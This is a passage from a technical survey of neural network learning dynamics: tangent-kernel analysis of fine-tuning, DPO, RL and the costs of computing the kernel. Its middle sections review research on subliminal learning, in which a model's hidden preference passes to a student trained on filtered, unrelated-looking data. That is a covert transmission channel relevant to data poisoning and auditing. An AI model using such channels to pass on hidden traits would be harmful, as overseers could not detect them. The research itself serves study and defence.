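| Rephrased answer, rejected answer or unrelated English sentence | Rises slightly, then falls |
| Words in random order | Falls throughout |

They attribute the pattern to two effects. The kernel spreads the upward push on the training answer to similar text, while the softmax takes probability from everything except the training answer. The second row suggests how a model might come to hallucinate by answering one question with phrases or facts it learned for another.

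The paper's explanation of the third row is less complete. In that explanation, the upward push fades as the error signal G shrinks, until the downward push is larger. But both pushes come from G, so shrinking G weakens them equally. The net change can reverse only if the direction of G or one of the other factors also changes.

During DPO, every tracked answer became less likely, including the preferred one. Over eight epochs, however, the summed log-probability of the likeliest token at each position of the preferred answer rose from −113 to −63. The squeezing effect predicts this shift of probability toward the likeliest tokens, which may help explain why models sometimes repeat themselves after preference training.

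The analysis also suggested an odd remedy, training on the rejected answers as well as the preferred ones before starting DPO. This raises the rejected answers' probability, so lowering it during DPO should do less damage. ChatGPT preferred the resulting model to the standard one in 47 per cent of comparisons before DPO and 69 per cent after four epochs of it. With Claude as the judge, the figure rose from 47 to 60 per cent. The other answers also lost probability more slowly, as predicted, although the new method also had the advantage of training on twice as many answers.

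*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the same effect in models that take images as well as text. It attributes the effect to "easy negatives", which are rejected answers that already have a small loss but still produce large, noisy gradients.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a reward r scores each answer that the model writes. Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, adapted the decomposition by putting the sampled tokens in place of the correct ones and multiplying by the reward:

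[Δ log π]ₘ = (η/N) Σᵢ E[ rᵢ Σₗ Aₘ Kₘₗ (eᵢₗ − πᵢₗ) ] + O(η²)

N is the number of questions, eᵢₗ marks the token the model sampled at position l of its answer to question i, and E is the average over the answers the current model would write. We can therefore describe a single step even though training changes the texts the model will write later.

Tomihari splits the kernel into two parts, as Tomihari and Sato did for classifiers:

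K = (φ·φ′)I + W J_φ J_φ′ᵀ Wᵀ

Here φ and φ′ are the last hidden representations at the two positions, J_φ and J_φ′ are their Jacobians, and W is the output matrix. The first part depends on the texts only through the dot product φ·φ′, which is usually positive. The average cosine similarity between representations of different texts was 0.61 in Pythia-2.8B and 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B.

If φ·φ′ is positive, the first part of the kernel raises a rewarded token more than any other, whatever the context. Models mostly sample tokens that are already likely, so Tomihari argues that positive rewards make a model more confident, which would explain why its answers become less varied.

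Rewarding a single sampled token raises its probability, but these changes can cancel on average. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and every answer earns a reward of 1. On average, the likelier token's logit gets a push of +0.1 in nine samples out of ten and −0.9 in the tenth, so the pushes sum to zero. The model's confidence rises only if the likelier tokens receive above-average rewards or, in a finite sample, happen to be drawn more often than their probabilities predict.

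In Tomihari's experiments, confidence rose during reinforcement learning. The second part of the kernel, which can better distinguish between contexts, contains W. Tomihari therefore proposed training W alone before training the whole model, and found that this sped up learning.

### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported a surprising side effect of training, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that referred to owls, then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers. The student came to prefer owls too. The effect occurs mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model.

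This is a good test of the one-step formula, which should connect training on numbers (x_u) to a question about favourite animals (x_o). Cloud and colleagues also built a simpler version using a digit classifier with ten digit outputs and three extra outputs. The teacher and student start with the same random weights. The teacher trains only on the digit outputs, and the student then learns to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. The student classifies digits far better than chance, even though it never trained on a digit.

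Their explanation considers one small step from the shared weights θ₀. Suppose the teacher's weights are θ₀ + δ, and let J(x) be the Jacobian of the outputs that the student copies. At the start, these outputs differ between the two networks by about J(x)δ. With the squared loss, the student's first step is therefore about

ηΣ J(x)ᵀJ(x)δ

and its inner product with δ is ηΣ‖J(x)δ‖², which is never negative. Whatever the training inputs, the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to δ. If the teacher reached δ by one gradient step on its own loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged, to first order.

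A teacher trained for many steps satisfies only the first conclusion, and only while δ is small enough for the linear approximation to hold. For the digit task, Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, calculated the cosine between the student's first step and δ for teachers trained for one to ten epochs. The linear approximation was always within 1 per cent of the true value. The cosine also predicted how well students would classify digits, with a rank correlation of about 0.95.

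### A kernel between two tasks

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, followed the student's outputs instead of its weights. They call the extra outputs "ghost" outputs. Write J_z for the Jacobian of the digit logits and J_h for that of the ghost outputs. A student step on a noise image x_u changes the log-probabilities for a digit x_o by about

−η A(x_o) K_zh(x_o, x_u) ∂ℓ/∂h, with K_zh(x_o, x_u) = J_z(x_o)J_h(x_u)ᵀ

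where ℓ is the copying loss and h holds the ghost outputs. This is the three-factor formula with a cross-task kernel in the middle. The two sets of outputs have separate final weights, so the kernel is nonzero only because they share the hidden layers.

Training one output of a network can change another output that shares a hidden unit with it. Suppose a hidden unit s(x) = b·x feeds a task output c₁s(x) and a second output c₂s(x) that the task doesn't train, with b = (1, 1) and c₁ = c₂ = 1. At x₁ = (1, 0), the task output is 1 and the target is 2. A gradient step of size 0.1 on this example changes b to (1.1, 1), which raises the second output at x₂ = (0.6, 0.8) from 1.4 to 1.46.

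The student starts from the same initial weights and takes a step of size 1 to copy the value 1.46 at x₂. Its b becomes (1.036, 1.048), so its task output at x₁ rises from 1 to 1.036, towards a target the student was not trained on. The cross-task kernel between x₁ and x₂ is 0.6. It enters the calculation once for the teacher and once for the student, so the rise is 0.1 × 1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036.

If c₂ were −1 in both networks, each kernel would be −0.6, and the product would still be positive. If the student alone started with c₂ = −1, its ghost output would be −1.4 instead of 1.4. Correcting that mismatch would push its task output down, away from the target.

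Li and colleagues obtain the same structure in larger networks, but each stage of the argument needs stronger assumptions.

| Result | Conditions |
|---|---|
| The ghost error changes the digit logits through K_zh | One small student step, at any point in training |
| The ghost error is about J_h(θ_student − θ_teacher) | Squared loss, and student weights close to the teacher's |
| The digit logits change by −ηη_T MMᵀ∂L/∂z, where M = K_zh(x_o, x_u) | Student at the shared starting weights; teacher trained for one step, on x_o itself |

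In the last row, η_T is the teacher's learning rate and L is its loss on x_o. A matrix of the form MMᵀ never turns a vector by more than 90°, so the student's step cannot raise the loss on x_o to first order. This guarantee applies only to x_o, the example on which the teacher took its single step.

The formula leads to two further predictions. First, less of the signal should get through when there are few ghost outputs, because the rank of MMᵀ is at most their number. Second, noise should work better than structured images, because it stimulates the hidden layers more broadly and is less likely to make the kernel vanish. Li and colleagues report that experiments on the digit task confirmed both.

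When the teacher takes many steps, δ is a sum of gradients computed on different examples and at different weights. Li and colleagues separate the teacher's steps on x_o from its steps on other examples and argue that the sum still has a helpful component. But the remaining terms can have either sign, so the algebra no longer guarantees that the total is helpful.

### Weak alignment over many steps

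In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) compared two gradients at each of the roughly 300 student steps in a run of the digit task. One was the gradient of the copying loss, and the other was the gradient that would have improved digit classification. Over 100 runs, the cosine between them was positive on 78 per cent of steps but averaged only 0.0075.

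That is very small but probably not negligible. The network has about 270,000 weights, and the cosine between two random directions in a space of that size is typically about ±0.002. A slight but persistent bias can add up over hundreds of steps, and the students reached an average accuracy of 55 per cent.

To test whether the alignment caused the learning, Kitkana and Arora removed the component of the copying gradient along the digit gradient whenever the two agreed. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent, which is chance, while the students copied the ghost outputs just as well as before. The alignment therefore matters, but the test exaggerates its effect because they left the gradient unchanged on steps where it made digit classification worse. Without helpful steps to offset these, the digit loss rose markedly. They also trained with Adam, whose rescaling can restore some of the removed component.

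### Different results in language models

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and OLMo-3 language models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Student models picked up the teacher's favourite animal when trained with LoRA and Adam, but not with full fine-tuning or with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), although SGD reached a similar training loss.

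Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by a steering vector, a fixed vector added to a model's hidden representations to change its behaviour. Instructing a teacher to love cats shifts its representations by some vector on average. Training a student on the teacher's numbers shifted the student's representations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the effect. Across 16 animals in Qwen, the preferences that students picked up were mostly ones that adding the vector directly could also produce.

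Blank and colleagues did find the pressure a kernel account would predict. Compared with ordinary number sequences, the teacher's numbers gave a gradient with a small but consistent component along the steering vector. Under SGD, however, a few LoRA weights with very large gradients dominated the updates and outweighed this component. Adam scales such gradients down. When the researchers froze these weights and gave all the others the same learning rate, SGD produced the effect too.

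Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, agree about full fine-tuning but not about SGD.

| | Blank and colleagues | Nief and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | No effect | No effect |
| LoRA with plain SGD, Qwen | No effect | About as strong as with AdamW |
| LoRA with Adam or AdamW, Llama | Clear effect | Almost none |

Blank and colleagues could not reproduce the result with the SGD settings that Nief and colleagues used. The two groups' standard settings differ in several ways, including the learning rate and the factor that multiplies the LoRA weights, so it is too early to say that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser.

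Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depends on the rank of the LoRA matrices, which limits how many independent directions each update can use. Qwen chose cats 39 per cent of the time at rank 8 and 1.4 per cent at rank 128, compared with 9.5 per cent before training. The rank-8 student chose cats only 2.6 per cent of the time when the researchers left out the standard system prompt, the opening instruction used during training. A kernel can in principle account for such sensitivity because it compares whole contexts, but nobody has calculated the kernel values that would confirm this.

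Madl found that a preference for a particular word could pass between language models whether or not they shared starting weights, even when that word was removed from the training loss. The signal was carried by other words whose rows in the output matrix were similar to that word's row. Making the word's row perpendicular to theirs almost eliminated the transfer.

### What the disagreement means for gradient flow

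The one-step formula allows a change to be arbitrarily small, so it is consistent with the failures with SGD and full fine-tuning. Cloud and colleagues' argument guarantees the sign of the student's movement towards the teacher but not its size. A student can satisfy this guarantee at its first step and still fit the numbers mainly by changing weights that have little to do with owls. Two students with the same training loss may also have reached it by very different paths.

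The argument does not apply directly to a teacher that has only been given an instruction, because its weights are the same as the student's and δ is zero. Steering vectors avoid this problem, because adding a vector v to a hidden layer has the same effect as adding v to that layer's biases. Replacing δ with v then shows that the student's first step in those biases never points against v. But students usually train weight matrices instead, and how much of this effect remains depends on which weights they train and how the optimiser scales the updates.

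Adam also changes the guarantee, because its diagonal matrix P makes the student's first step ηΣPJ(x)ᵀJ(x)δ, which can point away from δ. For example, if J = (1, 1), δ = (2, −1) and P multiplies the second weight's gradient by 3, the step is proportional to (1, 3), and its inner product with δ is −1. The student still moves toward the teacher when measured by an inner product that divides each weight's contribution by its entry in P. Subliminal learning is most reliable in runs that use Adam, so gradient flow with the ordinary kernel is the wrong model for those runs.

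The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is harder to reconcile with a fixed kernel. Malladi and colleagues' result on LoRA's initial kernel implies that both methods should change the model's answers about animals in nearly the same way if the rank is large enough, training is lazy and the optimiser is plain gradient descent. They do not, so the rank must be too low for that result to apply, the optimiser must treat the two sets of weights differently, or the kernel must change during training. Measuring the kernel between the number sequences and the animal questions throughout both kinds of training would help decide between these explanations.

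## How far can the analysis be trusted on a large trained language model?

Measuring the kernel between number sequences and questions about animals is hard because the Jacobian used to compute it rarely fits in memory. For a network with 100 million weights and 100 outputs, the Jacobian for one input has 10 billion entries. For 1,000 inputs, it has 10 trillion entries and takes about 40,000 GB at four bytes each, while the kernel matrix takes only 40 GB.

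### What one can compute

Many questions don't need the whole kernel. To first order, one gradient descent step changes a readout r by

−η ∇r·∇L

This equals the sum over training examples in the hidden-layer equation. Computing it takes one backward pass for the readout and one for the loss, even in a very large model. We need the kernel itself when we want its eigenvectors or the effect of each example on each output.

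*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) gives the amount of computation the standard method needs. The method multiplies Jacobians one layer at a time, so it never holds the whole Jacobian, but it still needs N²O²P multiplications for N inputs, O outputs and P weights. That is 10¹⁸ for the network above, and about 10²⁶ for a model with 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and the same number of inputs.

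The kernel's leading eigenvectors can be found without forming the matrix. For a vector v, one backward pass computes Jᵀv, and one forward pass of derivatives multiplies the result by J, which gives the product of the kernel and v. Lanczos iteration repeats such products and combines the results to find the leading eigenvectors. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues are much harder to compute, and they may be the ones that matter. Nikolaou and colleagues found that learning shifts towards small eigenvalues during pretraining, so late in a run the leading eigenvectors can describe directions in which almost no error remains.

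Wang and colleagues used random projection to shorten each LoRA gradient to 8,192 numbers, multiplying it by a matrix of random signs. The gradients of 36,000 candidate examples then took up 1.1 GB. Across four models and four domains, the kernel values kept almost the same order as without projection, with rank correlations of at least 0.987.

Projection adds a random error to each inner product. With p dimensions, the error is about 1/√p times the product of the two gradients' lengths, which for 8,192 dimensions is an error of about 0.011 in their cosine. In Kitkana and Arora's experiment on subliminal learning, the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075, so an error of this size on a single pair would have hidden it. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) shows that if the linearised model is off by δ on average and projection by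 ε, the weights chosen with projected gradients have a training loss that exceeds the lowest available by at most 2δ plus a multiple of ε. Using more dimensions reduces only the ε term.

A third shortcut sums the model's logits, so each input has only one gradient. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) justifies this for wide networks at initialisation, where the kernel between two inputs is nearly a multiple of the identity matrix, but it also finds that the kernels of most practical networks are very far from diagonal.

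This matters because the sum-of-logits kernel measures how much raising all the logits equally at one input raises them uniformly at another. Cross-entropy never pushes the logits in this way, and an equal rise in every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. For example, suppose a model has two logits and the kernel between two inputs has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 off it. The sum-of-logits kernel gives 1.9 per logit, but the kernel value for raising one logit against the other is only 0.1. The two values agree only if the off-diagonal entries are zero or, with more logits, cancel.

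Wang and colleagues argue that the cross terms between different logits nearly cancel in language models, because the rows of the output matrix point in roughly random directions. The gradients of different logits had an average cosine of only about 0.02. But with 100,000 logits, the cross terms would add up to about 2,000 times the exact kernel if they all had the same sign, so the shortcut's accuracy depends on their cancelling. The shortcut did preserve the order of the kernel values, with rank correlations of at least 0.957, so it is safer for ranking inputs than for predicting how far an output will move.

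Using fewer inputs also reduces the computation. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, estimated that computing a full kernel for the image classifier ResNet50 on 1.3 million ImageNet pictures would take at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. They replaced the training set with a small synthetic one whose gradients span nearly the same directions, which cut the number of Jacobian calculations by a factor of 20 to 100. With projection and further compression, the total reduction reached a factor of about 100,000 on a mid-sized image task. Their method keeps the directions that account for most of the sum of the eigenvalues, so it too can lose directions with small eigenvalues. It also describes the kernel at only one set of trained weights.

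### Do the kernel's eigenvectors match learned features?

If the leading eigenvectors correspond to features that a network uses, they could help researchers find those features without knowing what to look for. Modular addition is a good test because the features that networks learn for it are known. The network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must give the remainder when their sum is divided by p. Trained networks solve this with waves of various frequencies, called Fourier features.

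In a network with one hidden layer, the leading eigenvectors form two groups of about 2p each and align with the Fourier features. Part of this alignment exists before training because each number has its own input unit, which makes the first layer's kernel zero unless two inputs share a number in the same position. Shifting all the numbers leaves this pattern unchanged, so Fourier features are its natural eigenvectors. The alignment also changes during training, fastest near the onset of grokking, and the architecture alone would not explain that change.

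A one-layer transformer gives a stricter test because it uses only a few frequencies, which vary with the random seed. In the main run, the matching groups of eigenvectors scored between 3.86 and 3.97 out of 4 for overlap with the features the network used, while random vectors scored at most 0.16. The match was weaker in some other runs, especially one in which the network reached only 67 per cent test accuracy.

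The same method has been applied to Gemma-3-270M, a small Google language model, using 1,024 passages from simple children's stories. The analysis took the 25 leading eigenvectors at each layer for a single weight matrix and selected the one that best predicted a grammatical property of the model's next word. The baseline was principal component analysis of the activations, also with 25 directions per layer. The table gives the probability that a passage with the property scores higher than one without it, so 0.5 is chance.

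| Property of the next word | Best kernel eigenvector | Best principal component |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 0.994 | 0.964 |
| Verb | 0.968 | 0.934 |
| Adverb | 0.838 | 0.789 |
| Plural | 0.799 | 0.718 |
| Third person | 0.841 | 0.859 |

The kernel did better than principal components on 13 of the 14 properties, and on 11 of 14 in one repeat with different passages. But the comparison favours the kernel, because the properties describe the next word. The kernel contains the derivatives of the output, so it reflects how later layers use an activation to produce that word, whereas principal components reflect only how the activations vary.

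Lazy-training theory does not predict these matches, because these models did not train lazily. The experiments support the conjecture that the kernel's eigenvectors reveal features outside the lazy regime, but they don't explain why this would be so. The evidence is also correlational, since nobody has yet changed a model along one of these eigenvectors and shown that its use of the feature changes as expected.

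### Finite steps

The output equation is exact for gradient flow, but real training takes finite steps. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* (2026) measured the resulting error in Qwen3-4B-Instruct. For each of 100 factual prompts, the experiment moved one layer's weights along the gradient of a target logit and compared the logit's change with the linear prediction. The two agreed closely for steps of length up to 0.01, but the approximation failed at 0.1.

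This was the easiest case for a linear prediction, because each step followed the gradient of the logit being measured. The gradient of another readout may have a cosine of only 0.01 with the step. The linear change in that readout is then 100 times smaller than if the two were aligned, while the curvature term may not shrink at all. The same relative accuracy may require a step 100 times shorter, so a linear prediction that is accurate for the training examples may still be inaccurate for side effects.

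*Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared the nonlinear part of each step's loss change with the linear part. The ratio was small in most settings and below one in the rest. Staying below one is a weak standard, since it guarantees only that the step lowers the loss. For gradient descent, the ratio is ηs/2, where s is the curvature along the step. At the edge of stability, a step along the sharpest direction has a ratio of one, so it leaves the loss unchanged even though the linear part alone predicts a decrease.

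*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) found a correlation close to 1 between predicted and actual changes in the loss on individual tokens during pretraining, once the early steep fall in the loss had slowed. A high correlation shows that the predictions rank the tokens correctly, but they could still all be too large by the same factor.

Low numerical precision can also spoil the comparison when steps are too small. Near 0.02, numbers in the common 16-bit format FP16 are about 0.000015 apart. A step of 0.00001 is rounded up to 0.000015, but a step of 0.000005 is rounded to zero, so the weight doesn't move unless the optimiser keeps a more precise copy.

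### An optimiser with a memory

Adam divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. This scaling, written as a matrix P, changes the kernel from JJᵀ to JPJᵀ. Malladi and colleagues' kernel for sign-based updates describes the start of training, before any gradient history has built up. Later, P depends on the batches the model has already seen.

Suppose a model has two weights, the readout's gradient is (1, −1), and the current loss gradient is (3, 1). The table shows how one training step without momentum changes the readout.

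| Optimiser | Recent gradient sizes | Change in the readout |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Irrelevant | −2η |
| Adam | 3 and 2 | −0.5η |
| Adam | 3 and 1 | 0 |
| Adam | 3 and 0.5 | +η |

The weights and the batch are the same in every row, yet the readout can fall, stay the same or rise. To predict the next Adam step, we therefore need the optimiser's saved state as well as the model's weights and the next batch, but developers often don't release that state. This dependence on the saved state may partly explain why the experiments on subliminal learning found different results with Adam and plain gradient descent.

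Momentum spreads each batch's effect over several steps. With the usual setting of 0.9, the current gradient supplies a tenth of the current update, and the latest seven batches together supply about half. The kernel formula then needs a sum over past batches, each with the Jacobian from the step that used it. We also can't add up the effects of single examples, because each example changes P and hence the steps that the others cause.

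### Weight decay

Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights a little at every step, which adds −λ∇r·w to the velocity of a readout r. This term is not a sum over training examples and does not vanish when the errors do. For example, with squared loss and λ = 0.1, a model whose output is a single weight settles at 0.91 instead of its target of 1.

Whether weight decay undermines the linearisation depends on the learning rate and the length of the run. With a decay coefficient of λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, decay shrinks the weights by only 0.1 per cent over a fine-tuning run of 1,000 steps. Over a pretraining run of 100,000 steps at a rate of 0.0003, it leaves just 5 per cent of the initial weights' contribution, so a linearisation around those weights is of little use. In LoRA, decay usually applies to the added matrices and pulls the model back towards its pretrained weights,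 which tends to keep the linearisation accurate.

Weight decay can also change the kernel without changing the output. Transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations to a standard size. If some weights affect the output only through such a layer, halving them all leaves the output unchanged but doubles its derivative with respect to each of them. Their contribution to the kernel therefore quadruples, so the same learning rate has a larger effect.

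### Text that the model writes itself

In reinforcement learning, the inputs in the sum change as the model changes. To isolate this effect, consider a small example with a constant kernel. A model chooses between a right and a wrong answer, each with its own logit, and only the right answer earns a reward of 1. The model starts with a 1 per cent chance of choosing the right answer and trains by gradient flow with a learning rate of 1.

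If the model keeps training on answers it wrote at the start, it takes until time 279 to reach a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If it trains on its current answers instead, it gets there by time 54, because each improvement gives it more right answers to learn from. Both runs start with the same velocity and have the same kernel throughout.

Tomihari's equation also leaves out some of the randomness in a single step. It averages over every answer the model might write, but an actual step uses only a sample. With 16 attempts at this question, there is an 85 per cent chance that none is right, in which case none is rewarded and the model learns nothing from the step.

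Tomihari argues that the remainder after the linear term is negligible because practitioners use small learning rates and clip large gradients. *Beyond Entropy* (2026) checks this directly for reinforcement learning by comparing the predicted and actual change in the entropy of the model's output at one step. At a learning rate of one in a million, it reports that one neglected term contributes 5 per cent or less. However, the prediction starts from the logit changes that the optimiser actually produced, so the check tests the step from logits to entropy and not whether a kernel could have predicted the logits.

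### Long runs and pretraining

Even when linearisation predicts each training step accurately, a forecast made at the start can still be wrong. In the two-weight network that began at 0.1, tiny steps make each one-step prediction almost exact, but the initial linearisation put the final hidden value at five times its true size. Each one-step prediction uses the current Jacobian, which isn't available when the forecast is made. The guarantees for lazy training weaken over time for the same reason.

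Wang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the kernel can stay stable over a longer fine-tuning run. They compared kernels on 100 financial texts for four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, each fine-tuned in three ways, one of which trained all the weights. After ten epochs, the kernel's cosine similarity to the initial kernel was at least 0.985. In a 50-epoch run with Llama3-8B-Instruct, it stayed near 0.998 at ordinary learning rates. Training diverged at a rate 100 times higher than the lowest they tried.

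Even a kernel similarity of 0.985 leaves room for error, because the remainder of the kernel can be 17 per cent as large as the part that kept its direction. In one Llama run, the similarity dropped to 0.959 after the first epoch, which raises that figure to 29 per cent. It returned to 0.999 after the second, so comparing only the first and last kernels would have missed the drop.

Pretraining differs because the model starts with no useful features. Nikolaou and colleagues saw occasional sudden drops in the average eigenvalue that drives learning, and interpret them as moments when representations reorganise and make new eigenvectors usable. Their measurement can detect such a moment as it happens, but it can't predict when one will occur or which feature will form.

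### Checking the analysis on the model itself

The size of these errors depends on the model, data, optimiser and readout, so it is better to measure them in each case. The following test needs access to the weights and the optimiser's state.

1. Before training, choose a readout and a few hundred texts, including some that have nothing to do with the training data. Fix the token position at which to measure the readout in each text.
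2. Predict the change in each readout from the formula, including P, momentum and weight decay. Then calculate the update Δw that the optimiser is about to make, and predict the change again as ∇r·Δw.
3. Take the step with dropout and other random elements switched off, and measure the changes. Plot them against the predictions.
4. Restore the weights and the optimiser's state, halve the step, and repeat.
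5. Train for 10, 100 and 1,000 steps. At each point, compare the readouts with those of a linearised model trained separately from the same start on the same batches.
6. During this run, track the kernel's direction on a fixed set of inputs.

Comparing the two predictions in the second step separates two kinds of error. If ∇r·Δw is accurate but the formula is not, the readout is close to linear and the formula models the optimiser incorrectly.

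Halving the step helps to identify the cause of the error. If the cause is curvature, the relative error halves too, as in the three-weight network from the first section. If the relative error stays the same, the formula is probably missing something, such as a second route through tied embeddings. If it grows, the likely cause is rounding, and the test is worth repeating at higher precision.

The plot should have little scatter and a slope near one. A tight line with a slope of 0.3 supports claims about which texts will change most, but not how much they will change. Checking the unrelated texts separately also helps, because large effects on similar texts can hide useless predictions for the rest.

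Cosine similarity measures change in the kernel's direction, but it is a poor guide to the eigenvectors with small eigenvalues. It is more relevant to compare Θₜe with Θ₀e, where e is the vector of current errors, because these products determine how the outputs move. Both can be computed using the products of Jacobians and vectors described above.

If the test succeeds on one training step, it justifies a claim about the immediate effect of that batch on that checkpoint, with that optimiser state. If it succeeds at many checkpoints, one can explain a finished run as a series of small effects, each with its own kernel. Forecasting the run requires the linearised model to match the real one in the fifth step, and even then the forecast is justified only for similar data and about as many training steps as that comparison covered. A stable kernel direction makes such a match more likely, but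 the match must still be checked.

### Ranking examples without a forecast

Choosing training data requires less accuracy than predicting what training will do, because the examples only need to be ranked. Wang and colleagues scored each candidate example by its average kernel value with the examples from the target domain. On four tasks with Llama, average accuracy was 78.9 per cent when the added examples were chosen at random, 79.3 per cent when they were chosen by the similarity of their hidden representations, and 81.6 per cent when the kernel was used as well.

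It is less clear why the kernel helped. To first order, the product of two examples' loss gradients determines how a gradient descent step on one changes the loss on the other. But selecting examples by the similarity of their loss gradients gave Llama slightly lower accuracy than random selection over all eight tasks, 73.9 against 74.3 per cent. The kernel that worked better used the sum of the logits, which has no direct effect on the probabilities. The gain in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the kernel predicted the effects of training.

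| Question | What it requires | Support in language models |
|---|---|---|
| How will the next step change a readout? | Gradients of the readout and the loss, plus the optimiser's state | Good for small steps. *Dynamics Reveals Structure* tested effects on the trained logit itself, so side effects need their own check |
| Which training examples will be most useful? | Projected gradients at the starting weights | Moderate. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy, but for reasons the theory does not fully explain |
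| Where will a training run end? | A kernel with a stable direction, known future data and a model of the optimiser | Good for some short classification tasks, poor for others, and largely untested for long runs and reinforcement learning |
| When will a new feature emerge? | Equations for how the kernel itself changes | Very limited. Measurements can detect changes as they happen, but no method predicts them in a large model |
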